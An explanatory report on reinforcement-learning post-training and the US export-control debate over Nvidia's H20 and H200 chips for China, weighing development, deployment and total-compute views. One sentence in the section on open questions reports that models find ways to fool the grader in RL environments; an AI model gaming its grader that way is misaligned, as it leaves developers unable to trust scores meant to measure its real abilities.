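# Reinforcement-learning post-training as a faster use for newly arrived AI chips

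## How reinforcement learning uses chips, and why the H20 exists

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a stage in building a large language model. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The model attempts tasks, and developers score the attempts and adjust the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Both stages run on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted which of these chips Chinese companies may buy, and it has changed the restrictions several times.

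Each redrawing can produce a chip inflow, a sudden increase in the AI chips available to a country or company. The recipient can combine the new chips into one large cluster and pretrain a new model, which is slow. It can also use them immediately on an existing model, either to generate attempts for reinforcement learning or to let the model compute longer on each task. How much this faster route can achieve matters most for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The H20 is slow at the arithmetic that dominates pretraining, but it has fast memory, which matters more when a model is generating text.

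### Pretraining and the tightly coupled cluster

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure that uses them to compute how probable each possible next token is in a given text. A token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, software runs batches of text through the model and compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually follow. It then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would have made the correct tokens more probable, and adjusts all the weights slightly. Repeating this step many thousands of times produces a base model.

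Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the gradient. A model with 70 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the peak of an Nvidia H100, would need more than 130 years. The computing power used for a frontier training run has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

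So thousands of chips have to share each step. Each chip, or group of chips, computes a gradient from its part of the batch. All copies of the model must change in the same way, so the chips have to average their gradients before any of them can continue. For the 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per number, one full set of gradients is 140 gigabytes. Sending one set between two sites that each held a copy of the model would take nearly two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line, and in the simplest form of the method this happens at every step. A large model also does not fit in a single chip's memory, so developers split it across several chips, which pass intermediate results to one another many times within a step.

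Exchanging gradients at every training step requires a tightly coupled cluster, in which fast links join many chips. Building one requires a suitable site, a great deal of power in one place, and a specialised network, all of which must be ready before training starts. McGuire expects that Chinese companies with large numbers of new Nvidia chips would want them in single locations so that they could be linked this way.

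### One iteration of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts with a finished base model, or a later version of it, and an RL environment, which consists of a task, the software in which the model acts, and a grader that scores what the model does. DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). "Policy" here means the model in its role of choosing actions, which for a language model are tokens.

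Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?", to which the correct answer is 408. The software gives the model this prompt four times, and because the model picks each token partly at random, it produces four different texts. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The grader gives a rollout 1 if its final answer is 408 and 0 otherwise.

| Rollout | Final answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
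| A | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 398 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 408 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 418 | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds what GRPO adds. A rollout's advantage is its score minus the mean score of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct rollouts get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a prompt. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the rest of its group, which avoids the memory and computation that network needs but requires several rollouts per prompt.

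The policy update then changes the model's weights based on the scored rollouts. For every token of every rollout, the software divides the probability the model now gives the token by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout. It multiplies this ratio by the rollout's advantage and shifts the weights to raise the average of these products. This makes tokens in A and C more probable and tokens in B and D less probable. A limit keeps each update small. With the common setting of 0.2, the method stops counting increases in the ratio beyond 1.2, so if a token in rollout A had a probability of 0.20, raising it above 0.24 adds nothing further to the average. The original version of GRPO also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts too far from a reference copy of itself.

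Every token in rollout A gets the same advantage, including any clumsy or irrelevant ones, so the procedure doesn't identify which lines of the model's working were good. Useful patterns emerge only because they appear more often in successes than in failures, and this takes very many rollouts. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 per question.

The group also has to contain both successes and failures. If all four rollouts had ended in 408, the mean would have been 1 and every advantage zero. The advantages would also have been zero if all four had failed. In either case, the chips would have generated four texts without changing the weights. With one success in four, the correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success changes the weights more than a common one.

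Finally, the new weights go back to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next iteration begins with fresh prompts. Developers can alternate between rollouts and policy updates on the same chips, or run them on separate groups of chips, which is called disaggregated RL. The group that performs the updates is the trainer pool. If the generating chips keep working during an update, some rollouts come from an outdated model. A rollout's staleness is the number of weight updates between the model version that generated it and the current one. Too much staleness makes the probability ratios in the update unreliable.

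The loop moves data differently from pretraining. Chips writing different rollouts don't need to exchange data. Text and scores go to the trainer pool, and even a 10,000-token rollout is only tens of kilobytes of text. New weights go the other way, and for the 70-billion-parameter model they total 140 gigabytes, but they are sent only once per update. The trainer pool's chips compute and exchange gradients just as a pretraining cluster does, though the pool may be far smaller.

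### Prefill, decode and inference-time compute

Generating a rollout is inference, which means running the model, and inference has two phases that load a chip very differently. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, and each weight it fetches from memory is used for hundreds or thousands of tokens at once. The speed of prefill therefore depends mostly on how fast the chip can multiply and add.

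During decode, the chip generates the output one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new token. Speed is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a second the chip can move between its memory and its processors. If a model has 32 billion parameters at two bytes each, its weights take up 64 gigabytes, and a chip that moves 4 terabytes a second needs 16 milliseconds to read them once. The arithmetic for one token is about 64 billion operations, which any chip in the table further down can finish in less than half a millisecond, so the processors are idle most of the time. Operators reduce this waste by decoding many texts together, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each text. But each text also needs its own store of intermediate results, which grows with the text's length and which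 the chip must also read for every token. Memory size therefore limits how many long texts a chip can handle at once.

Rollouts for reasoning tasks are mostly decode, because a short question leads to a long chain of reasoning. The policy update is more like prefill, because the texts are already complete and the chip can process all their tokens in parallel. Computing the gradient adds further arithmetic. The rollouts therefore rely heavily on memory and the update on raw processing power, so which chip suits reinforcement learning depends on how the time divides between the two.

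The same kind of computation can also go into a finished model. Inference-time compute is computation used on a task while the weights stay unchanged. The model may write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts from which some rule selects one. Without the grader, a majority vote over the four rollouts above (408, 398, 408 and 418) still picks 408. Four attempts have given a more dependable answer than one, but the model has learned nothing and will need four attempts again next time. Reinforcement learning generates its rollouts once and keeps the gain in the weights, whereas inference-time compute has to be repeated for every task. However, it needs no update and no trainer pool, and it can begin on the day the chips are running. The think tank IFP observed in the spring of 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 can use very large amounts of computation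 to improve their reasoning in this way.

### Four Nvidia chips

The chips discussed here all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which is now two generations behind the company's newest. The H100 is the standard model, and the H200 is the same processor with more and faster memory. Nvidia made the H800 and later the H20 to comply with American export rules. The computing power and memory bandwidth figures for the H20 and H800 come from the papers on StreamRL and RollArt, two systems for disaggregated RL. The other figures are Nvidia's published specifications for the server versions.

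| Chip | Dense BF16 compute (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip links (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H800 | 989.5 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H100 | 989.5 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |

One TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations a second. BF16 is a 16-bit number format common in training. "Dense" means the figure excludes a shortcut for matrices with many zeros, which doubles the figure on Nvidia's data sheets. The links connect chips in the same server or rack and are much faster than the network between servers.

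The H20 has 15 per cent of the H800's computing power, but 19 per cent more memory bandwidth and links to other chips that are more than twice as fast. An engineer trying to build a good general-purpose chip would not choose these proportions, and their effect on the speed of rollouts is not obvious.

### How the thresholds produced the H20

The October 2022 rule barred exports to China of chips that matched or exceeded Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip. A chip needed a licence only if it reached the limits for both processing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's processing power but reduced the link speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. By IFP's count, the H800 was on the Chinese market for nearly seven months before the United States blocked it.

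The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, imposed the block in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). This second rule dropped the link test, which brought the H800 and the older A800 under the controls. It relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers being processed. TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800, for the H800 and 148 × 16 = 2,368 for the H20.

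A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence. Below that figure, the requirement also depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This is meant to stop buyers getting round the limit with many small, efficient chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a licence if its density is at least 1.6, and one with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs a licence if its density is at least 3.2. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 around these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, just under 3.2.

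These tests did not include memory bandwidth, so Nvidia had no reason to reduce it, and the H20 has about eight times as much memory bandwidth per unit of TPP as the H800. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, a research note from July 2025, describes the H20, as was common then, as poorly suited to training large models and ideal for inference. IFP agreed, but argued that the controls date from a time when inference played little part in frontier development, whereas developers now use it to produce training data and to run reinforcement learning. By that argument, the controls allowed the sale of a chip suited to what was becoming a large part of training.

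IFP also pointed out that US export controls treated high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that gives AI chips their speed in decode, inconsistently. Since December 2024 the United States had controlled this memory when it was sold separately, but it could go to China freely as part of an H20. IFP proposed either extending the control to chips that carry such memory or adding bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density.

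### Permission and its withdrawal, 2024 to 2026

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 and sold it to Chinese customers from 2024 without needing a licence. On 9 April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single exporter without a published rule. The letter covered the H20 and chips of equivalent performance, according to Rhodium Group.

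The legal ground was a separate provision that forbids exports for use in Chinese supercomputers, which IFP had urged BIS to use shortly before Nvidia disclosed the letter. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, and IFP calculated that some 2,700 of them in one facility reach the threshold for a supercomputer. IFP reasoned that the buyers would have had to spread the order over roughly 500 sites to stay within the law, and thought this unlikely because AI data centres gain so much from concentration. This argument is persuasive for pretraining but less so for a buyer who wants the chips for rollouts, since rollouts do not depend on one another. IFP also cited reports by the Chinese company Tencent, which suggested that the company had already used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model.

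The block lasted about three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump on 10 July 2025, and on 14 July the company announced that it would resume applying for licences and that the government had assured it they would be granted. Officials gave conflicting reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the reversal was a concession in return for rare-earth magnets, Rhodium Group reports, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such exchange. Lutnick also said that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Permission to sell the H20 could now change with trade talks, and sales also depended on Beijing, which refused to let the chips in for a time. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips.

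China later gained access to better chips, at least on paper. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formalized the change in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such license applications, but it now reviews them case by case. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the ceiling as a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, well above the H200's roughly 15,800. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, the rule now also limits memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second, well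 above the H200's 4,800.

The conditions affect how many chips can reach China. Under the text in the Federal Register, a maker's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep barred parties from gaining remote access, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips. The US government also receives 25 per cent of the proceeds, a payment that Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). An American licence did not ensure delivery. Nvidia said in an August 2026 securities filing that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

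Chinese developers had meanwhile been renting Nvidia's best chips, which they could not import, over the network from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release of 15 November, announced a rule against the practice, effective 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a total of more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) puts this limit at roughly 750 H100s or H200s. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the capacity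 among several buildings, because it applies across linked data centres that share resources and workloads. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company.

The new limit is again based on processing power, and it applies only to chips in the export categories for advanced processors. IFP's 2025 analysis placed the H20 in a lower category. If that classification still holds, the overseas rule does not cover the H20. The gap may matter little, since a Chinese company renting chips abroad has no reason to choose one that Nvidia weakened for sale in China.

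On 17 November 2026, two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports. The halt covers both the H20 and the H200, since both are Hopper chips. The US government still allowed sales of both to vetted Chinese companies at that point, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products in China in the quarter that had just ended. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not indicate whether it was permanent.

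Kress was standing in for Huang, who had resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Within days of his return, manufacturing partners told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia was holding back their server orders, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. One source called the halt temporary, until the government explains how to apply for the new licences. In written remarks to Congress at the start of December, Huang again argued for selling to China within the limits that national security requires. The Korea Times' account of those remarks does not mention Hopper shipments resuming.

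## Three views of what inference chips add

How much China loses while Nvidia holds back its Hopper chips depends on what Chinese developers could do with them. Analysts and officials have argued about this since early 2025, mostly about the H20, and their answers fall into three groups. On the development view, a chip that is good at inference now directly helps developers build better models. On the deployment view, it mainly helps them run existing models. On the total-compute view, the distinction hardly matters, because a new chip of either kind takes over some work and frees another chip for training.

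Suppose a Chinese company has a good base model and 10,000 H800s, with 5,000 used for training and 5,000 for serving customers. It then receives 100,000 H20s. On the development view, the H20s can generate rollouts as soon as they are running, while the training H800s perform the policy updates that improve the model. On the deployment view, the company can serve many more customers with a model about as good as before. On the total-compute view, the H20s take over serving customers, and the 5,000 H800s that did so join the training cluster. A real company could do some of each, so the views disagree about which use adds the most.

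The H20 has high memory bandwidth but little processing power, which makes this hard to settle from a data sheet. At the peak rates given above, the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in April 2025 match about 194,000 H800s in operations per second and about 1.55 million H800s in memory bandwidth. IFP described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, the American company xAI's cluster and then the largest AI cluster in the world, but that comparison counts chips. The order had only about as much processing power as Colossus, which consisted mostly of H100s and H200s.

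### The development view

The case for treating inference chips as development chips has three premises: improving a model now relies heavily on inference, the H20 is good at inference, and inference doesn't have to happen in one place. If all three hold, a shipment adds development capacity as soon as operators install the chips.

Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, give the most detailed support for the first premise. Developers may generate hundreds of rollouts per question, and RL involves other inference too. Where no simple check exists, as with writing or medical advice, a second model grades the answers against written criteria. Developers also run models repeatedly to find suitable questions. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL, but each had to be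 as hard as possible while remaining within the model's abilities. Patel and AJ conclude that RL can need little data and still use computing power very inefficiently.

Inference also produces synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes a loop in which a reasoning model writes good training examples, developers use them to improve a base model, and RL turns it into a stronger reasoning model, which writes better examples. He expects automated research to extend the loop. With more inference chips, a company could run more AI agents that propose and test changes to the next model, and he thinks even a small early lead in inference could grow into a decisive one. However, he acknowledges that the experiments needed to test those changes also require training compute, which limits this last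 claim.

The second premise is usually stated as a figure. IFP wrote that the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, and Patel and AJ also rate it above the H100. Somala specifies that the H20's peak output is 20 per cent higher, and its delay between tokens 25 per cent lower, when the chip handles few texts at once. Rollout generation normally involves decoding many texts together, so the figure may not apply to it. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention shrinks the stored intermediate results for each text by more than 90 per cent. Somala notes that this makes processing power, the H20's weak point, matter more for short and medium-length texts, but he argues that memory remains the constraint for long ones.

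Patel and AJ argue that RL needs a lot of computing power but does not need all of it on one site. A developer can generate and check synthetic data in one data centre and train on it in another. Companies build their inference clusters for the busiest hours, so many chips are idle for the rest of the day. Patel and AJ know of at least one lab that uses these idle chips to generate training data. They also cite Intellect-2, a reasoning model that the company Prime Intellect trained with RL on computers around the world. Intellect-2 shows that distributed RL is possible, but it is little evidence of whether the approach is competitive at the frontier. Patel and AJ say "the jury is out" on how far RL can decentralise, and they still expect pretraining to need the largest data centres.

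Somala thinks China in particular would benefit. Many Chinese companies bought GPUs in 2023 for language models they later abandoned. He cites An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who observed that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs are really collections of unconnected chips in different places. Such chips are poorly suited to pretraining but can still do inference. Somala is less convincing when he calculates that, if controls left China with a fifteenth of America's hardware, a thirtyfold advantage in efficiency would still let it run twice as much inference as America. The thirtyfold figure comes from comparing the costs of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, and the advantage would disappear once American companies used the same methods.

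The most important qualification to the development view also comes from Patel and AJ, who wrote in June 2025 that the shortage of chips for RL did not matter in the short term, because RL was using only tens of thousands of GPUs that year. IFP's order of 1.3 million H20s was for three companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Even if each had devoted 100,000 of them to RL, a million would have been left for other work. So in 2025 the H20s could have added to development at once, but most would have gone to other work, however well they suited RL. Patel and AJ expected the shortage to hurt China in the medium term, as developers spent more on RL, and called the effect of the April ban on Chinese inference severe.

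The development view was common among opponents of the July 2025 reversal of that ban. Twenty national security experts, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities" in a letter to the commerce secretary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA’s chip sales to China* (2025). Ten days earlier, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to the secretary that H20s had directly enabled DeepSeek's development work. It is unclear how much they contributed. IFP counts H20s together with H800s, which are far better suited to training, when it says that Nvidia's chips trained DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

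People who hold this view want to stop the shipments and control what makes the chip useful. IFP made two proposals. Extending the memory rules to whole chips would have been simpler because the thresholds already existed, while a separate bandwidth limit would have been easier to adjust as the technology changed. Somala argues for acting quickly because export controls take one or two years to have their full effect, as buyers keep using the chips they already own, and inference chips stay useful longer than training chips. Delaying controls on the H20 would therefore do more harm than the same delay did with the H800. IFP did not think Huawei could fill the gap. It estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60 per cent of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had stockpiled enough parts for only about a million of them.

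### The deployment view

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* is the fullest defence of the deployment view. Leicht reconstructs the reasoning that might lead a serious American government to sell the chip, but says at the end that he is still not sure selling it is a good idea.

His technical premise is that an actor with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, which makes the H20 "a chip for deployment, not development". He concedes that this line has blurred, because owners of H20s can improve and customise models they already have, and RL can produce large gains. But someone has to pretrain the base model first, and in his reconstruction the important difference is that H20s can't be used for that.

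Leicht's premise is plausible for a developer with only H20s, though that depends on what counts as "competitive". Tencent may have trained a large model on H20s, as IFP reported, and enough H20s can in principle match any amount of processing power. A bigger problem with the premise is that large Chinese developers have other chips. Somala points to their stocks of A100s, A800s and H800s, bought before the rules tightened, and to a growing supply of Huawei chips. They also have strong base models. A company that lacks only the capacity to generate rollouts could use H20s to develop its models further, even if it could never have built the base models on them. The premise applies better to the next generation of base models, which would be slow and expensive to train on H20s.

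The rest of Leicht's argument is strategic. He holds that the 2022 controls were narrowly meant to keep China from building frontier AI without obstructing its economic growth. He quotes Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, who said in Beijing in 2024 that the United States was not trying to contain China or hold it back. China adapted by no longer counting on American training chips and by planning to spread AI through its whole economy, which takes a great deal of inference. A ban on inference chips would hinder those plans, and Beijing might conclude that American controls now aimed at Chinese growth in general. Leicht doesn't claim to know how it would respond. He mentions sabotage of American AI projects, wider controls on raw materials and an earlier move against Taiwan, which are risks a government has reason to avoid if it believes it is winning.

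Leicht adds that while Chinese companies run their models on Nvidia's chips, they put less effort into making models and software work well with Huawei's. He expects Chinese chip production to meet domestic demand eventually, whatever the United States exports, so H20 sales would matter for only a few years. He suspects that delaying the integration with Huawei's chips could outweigh the extra deployment that H20s would allow in those years.

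American officials defended the H20 sales in simpler terms. Lutnick said that the United States did not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips, and that "fourth best is where we've come out" (Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and stressed the need to take market share from Huawei (Lowe 2025, *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, was asked why the government had let H20 exports proceed while tightening other controls. He answered that the highest-end semiconductors must stay out of China (Center for Strategic and International Studies 2025, transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*). In August 2025, President Trump called the H20 obsolete and said that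 Huawei had a similar chip (remarks reproduced in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*).

These statements rank chips on a single scale from best to worst. But the H20's performance varies by workload, so "fourth best" describes its place in pretraining and perhaps not in RL. Nvidia made a different argument, telling Tom's Hardware in August 2025 that the H20 "is not a military product or for government infrastructure", that China had plenty of domestic chips, and that a ban would bring no security benefit. This addresses concerns about military use, but not whether a commercial developer could use H20s to make a stronger model. The claim of plentiful domestic supply is also hard to reconcile with orders for 1.3 million H20s.

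A person can accept the deployment view and still want to stop the sales. Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (AI Frontiers magazine), opposes exports although he thinks the H20 would "not necessarily" enable China to develop more advanced models. He worries that with enough H20s, Chinese companies could serve many more users and run far more autonomous agents at once, and so get much more economic value from the models they already have. Leicht treats this economic value as a reason to allow the sales. The two largely agree about what the chip would do but disagree about whether the United States should try to slow China's economy.

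### The total-compute view

Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, considers the H20 a poor chip for training, but he thinks the number the United States sells matters more. In the ChinaTalk discussion of August 2025, he agreed with the administration that the goal of keeping China from training on better chips was "still being achieved" with the H20. He still opposed the sales, because the chip is very good at running models that reason at length and at generating text from which developers train the next models. He added that chips in general increase a country's total capacity for both training and deployment. He also said that a rule meant to stop only the training of large systems is difficult to write precisely because AI keeps changing.

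Heim and the historian Chris Miller discussed quantities that were large relative to Chinese production. American officials had estimated that Huawei would produce about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, compared with roughly 10 million from the United States and its suppliers. A million H20s would be five times the Huawei figure. Heim said that selling a few thousand would be very different, and that if he could ask for one thing, it would be a lower quantity.

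On this view, new inference chips take over work inside a company and free its better chips for other uses. Patel and AJ describe how DeepSeek served its models at only about 20 tokens a second, slowly enough that users noticed, so that it could batch many requests together and keep as many chips as possible for internal use. A company in that position could use new H20s to serve customers and move better chips to research. Leicht describes the same possibility for smuggled training chips that currently have to do inference. But new H20s can free only the chips whose work they take over. If a company already serves customers on H20s or Huawei chips, more H20s won't free any chips suitable for pretraining.

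Leicht objects that Beijing would see a limit on total compute as a limit on growth, however technical its wording. The American government has said repeatedly that AI will drive future growth, and China intends to use it throughout its economy. Leicht nevertheless relies on substitution in an argument against the sales that he considers weighty. An H20 shipped today, he argues, frees a comparable Huawei chip for export later, and Chinese chips could then compete with American ones in other countries.

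Heim suggested a compromise in which Chinese companies could rent American chips over the network. American companies would earn the money, and the United States could later cut off access. Leicht liked the idea but doubted it would reassure China, which would not want its economy to depend on foreign data centres that someone else can switch off. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad has since made large-scale renting harder.

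The total-compute view also looks stronger or weaker depending on the unit of measurement. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) argues that the strategically important measure is performance per dollar across a whole cluster, since buyers can usually make up for weaker chips with more of them. It estimates the computing power produced in 2026 in operations per second. On that measure, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much as China without exports or smuggling. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would reduce the ratio to between 6.7 and 1.2, depending on Chinese demand and on how far American companies use a low-precision number format that only newer chips support. A million H20s would barely change such a total because they perform few operations per second, but they would add a great deal of memory bandwidth. Adding up H20s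 and H800s therefore requires a conversion rate between the two, which differs between pretraining and rollouts.

The Institute for Progress also argues that exports to China can both add to China's supply of chips and reduce America's. Nvidia's older and newer chips use much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity, so when supply is short, a chip made for China may leave an American buyer without one. The group had made this point about the H20 in April, arguing that the factories would be busy with or without Chinese orders.

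### How the H200 changed the argument

In December 2025 the debate moved to the H200, which is good at both arithmetic and memory access and so suits training as well as deployment. The Institute for Progress found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still used mainly Hopper chips, and expected H200s to remain useful for training frontier models throughout 2026. It calculated that Chinese developers could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as the American ones for about 50 per cent more money. It also made the development argument that if AI systems speed up AI research, the country with more inference compute could extend its lead in capability.

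In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) similarly conclude that H200 sales help Chinese companies make up their shortage of computing power and train frontier models in the short term. They cite an estimate that the new policy would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They doubt that the sales would make China dependent on American technology. Beijing was reportedly making approval of some imports conditional on purchases of domestic chips, so the H200s might mainly fill the gap until Chinese production catches up. Tang and Tran also complain that Washington has never settled whether the controls are meant to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth, or only influence the conditions under which it grows.

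The administration's case for selling the H200 no longer depended on what kind of chip it was. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in January 2026 that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This resembles Leicht's commercial argument without his technical premise. The rule includes elements of each camp's position, since it limits processing power, memory bandwidth and quantity. The bureau says these conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

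The bandwidth ceiling favours the development view in form only, because it excludes neither the H20 nor the H200. The limit on quantity has more effect, since a million H200s provide about as much processing power as 6.7 million H20s, but it applies to each product separately and doesn't cap China's total. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues more broadly that controls based on a chip's performance level do not protect America's relative advantage in computing power. The administration reportedly planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the state of the art. Chinese chips are further behind. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. A fixed delay therefore lets China buy better chips than it can make, and the gap should widen, because Huawei expects its chips to improve more slowly than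 Nvidia's.

All three views assume that the chips arrive. CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, even though the United States had issued licences, and that the government told companies to halt their orders. The government later let a handful of companies import some. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China in a single quarter later that year, so the barrier was not complete. Beijing's reluctance is some evidence that it does not see an urgent need for every chip. But CSIS attributes the reluctance to a preference for domestic suppliers, and the chips could still be very useful to the companies that wanted them.

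### Five questions that divide the views

Better evidence about RL would not settle whether the United States should sell chips to China. Hausenloy and Leicht show that two people can agree about what a chip does and draw opposite conclusions. But the three views also make different predictions about what happens to Chinese models after China receives more chips, and measurements can at least partly answer the questions behind those predictions.

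One question is how well the H20 generates rollouts. The development view depends on the chip keeping its advantage when it decodes many long texts at once, and in the total-compute view, the answer determines how much each H20 adds. If the chip performs well only with a few texts at a time, counting chips overstates the inflow of compute.

Patel and AJ think that much of the work in RL can be spread over several sites, though they are unsure how much. If most of it still required a tightly coupled cluster, inference chips' suitability for RL would be of limited use. How much these chips add depends on how many trainer chips a given number of rollouts requires, and whether Chinese companies already have enough suitable ones. Comparing the number needed with the number available also shows when freeing a few better chips would achieve more than adding many weaker ones.

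Leicht's distinction between improving a model and building a frontier model also depends on how much additional RL helps. The distinction is sound if RL soon reaches a limit set by the base model, but much weaker if tenfold increases in rollouts keep producing large gains.

Using more chips for RL also requires more tasks. Patel and AJ describe building RL environments as slow and prone to failure, partly because models find ways to fool the grader. If tasks are the scarce input, a company that receives 100,000 H20s may not have enough tasks to use all the chips.

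Somala counts inference-time compute as a source of capability in its own right. If its effect is large and applies to many kinds of task, even chips used only for deployment would make Chinese AI more capable, and would do so sooner than any form of training. If the effect is small, the chips would mostly let more people use models of the same quality.

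## Whether an H20 is a good chip for rollouts

An H20 reads its memory about a fifth faster than an H800, but it does arithmetic less than a sixth as fast. Which difference matters more depends on how many operations a task requires for each byte the chip reads. An H20 can perform 148 trillion operations and read 4 trillion bytes per second, so its balance point is 37 operations per byte. An H800 can perform 989.5 trillion operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which puts its balance point at about 295. Memory bandwidth limits the speed of tasks that fall below a chip's balance point, and processing power limits the speed of tasks above it.

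### Batch size

During decode, the chip multiplies each weight by a number derived from the text and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations for a weight that takes up two bytes in BF16, so decoding one text requires one operation per byte. Decoding 20 texts together requires 20 operations per byte, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it 20 times. An H20 therefore runs out of processing power at about 37 texts and an H800 at about 295. Eight-bit weights don't change these numbers, because they halve the bytes to read and both chips do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

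The table applies this to a model with 32 billion parameters on a single chip running at its peak rates. It leaves out the intermediate results that the chip has to store for each text.

| Texts decoded together | H20 (tokens/s) | H800 (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 52 |
| 32 | 2,000 | 1,675 |
| 128 | 2,310 | 6,700 |
| 512 | 2,310 | 15,460 |

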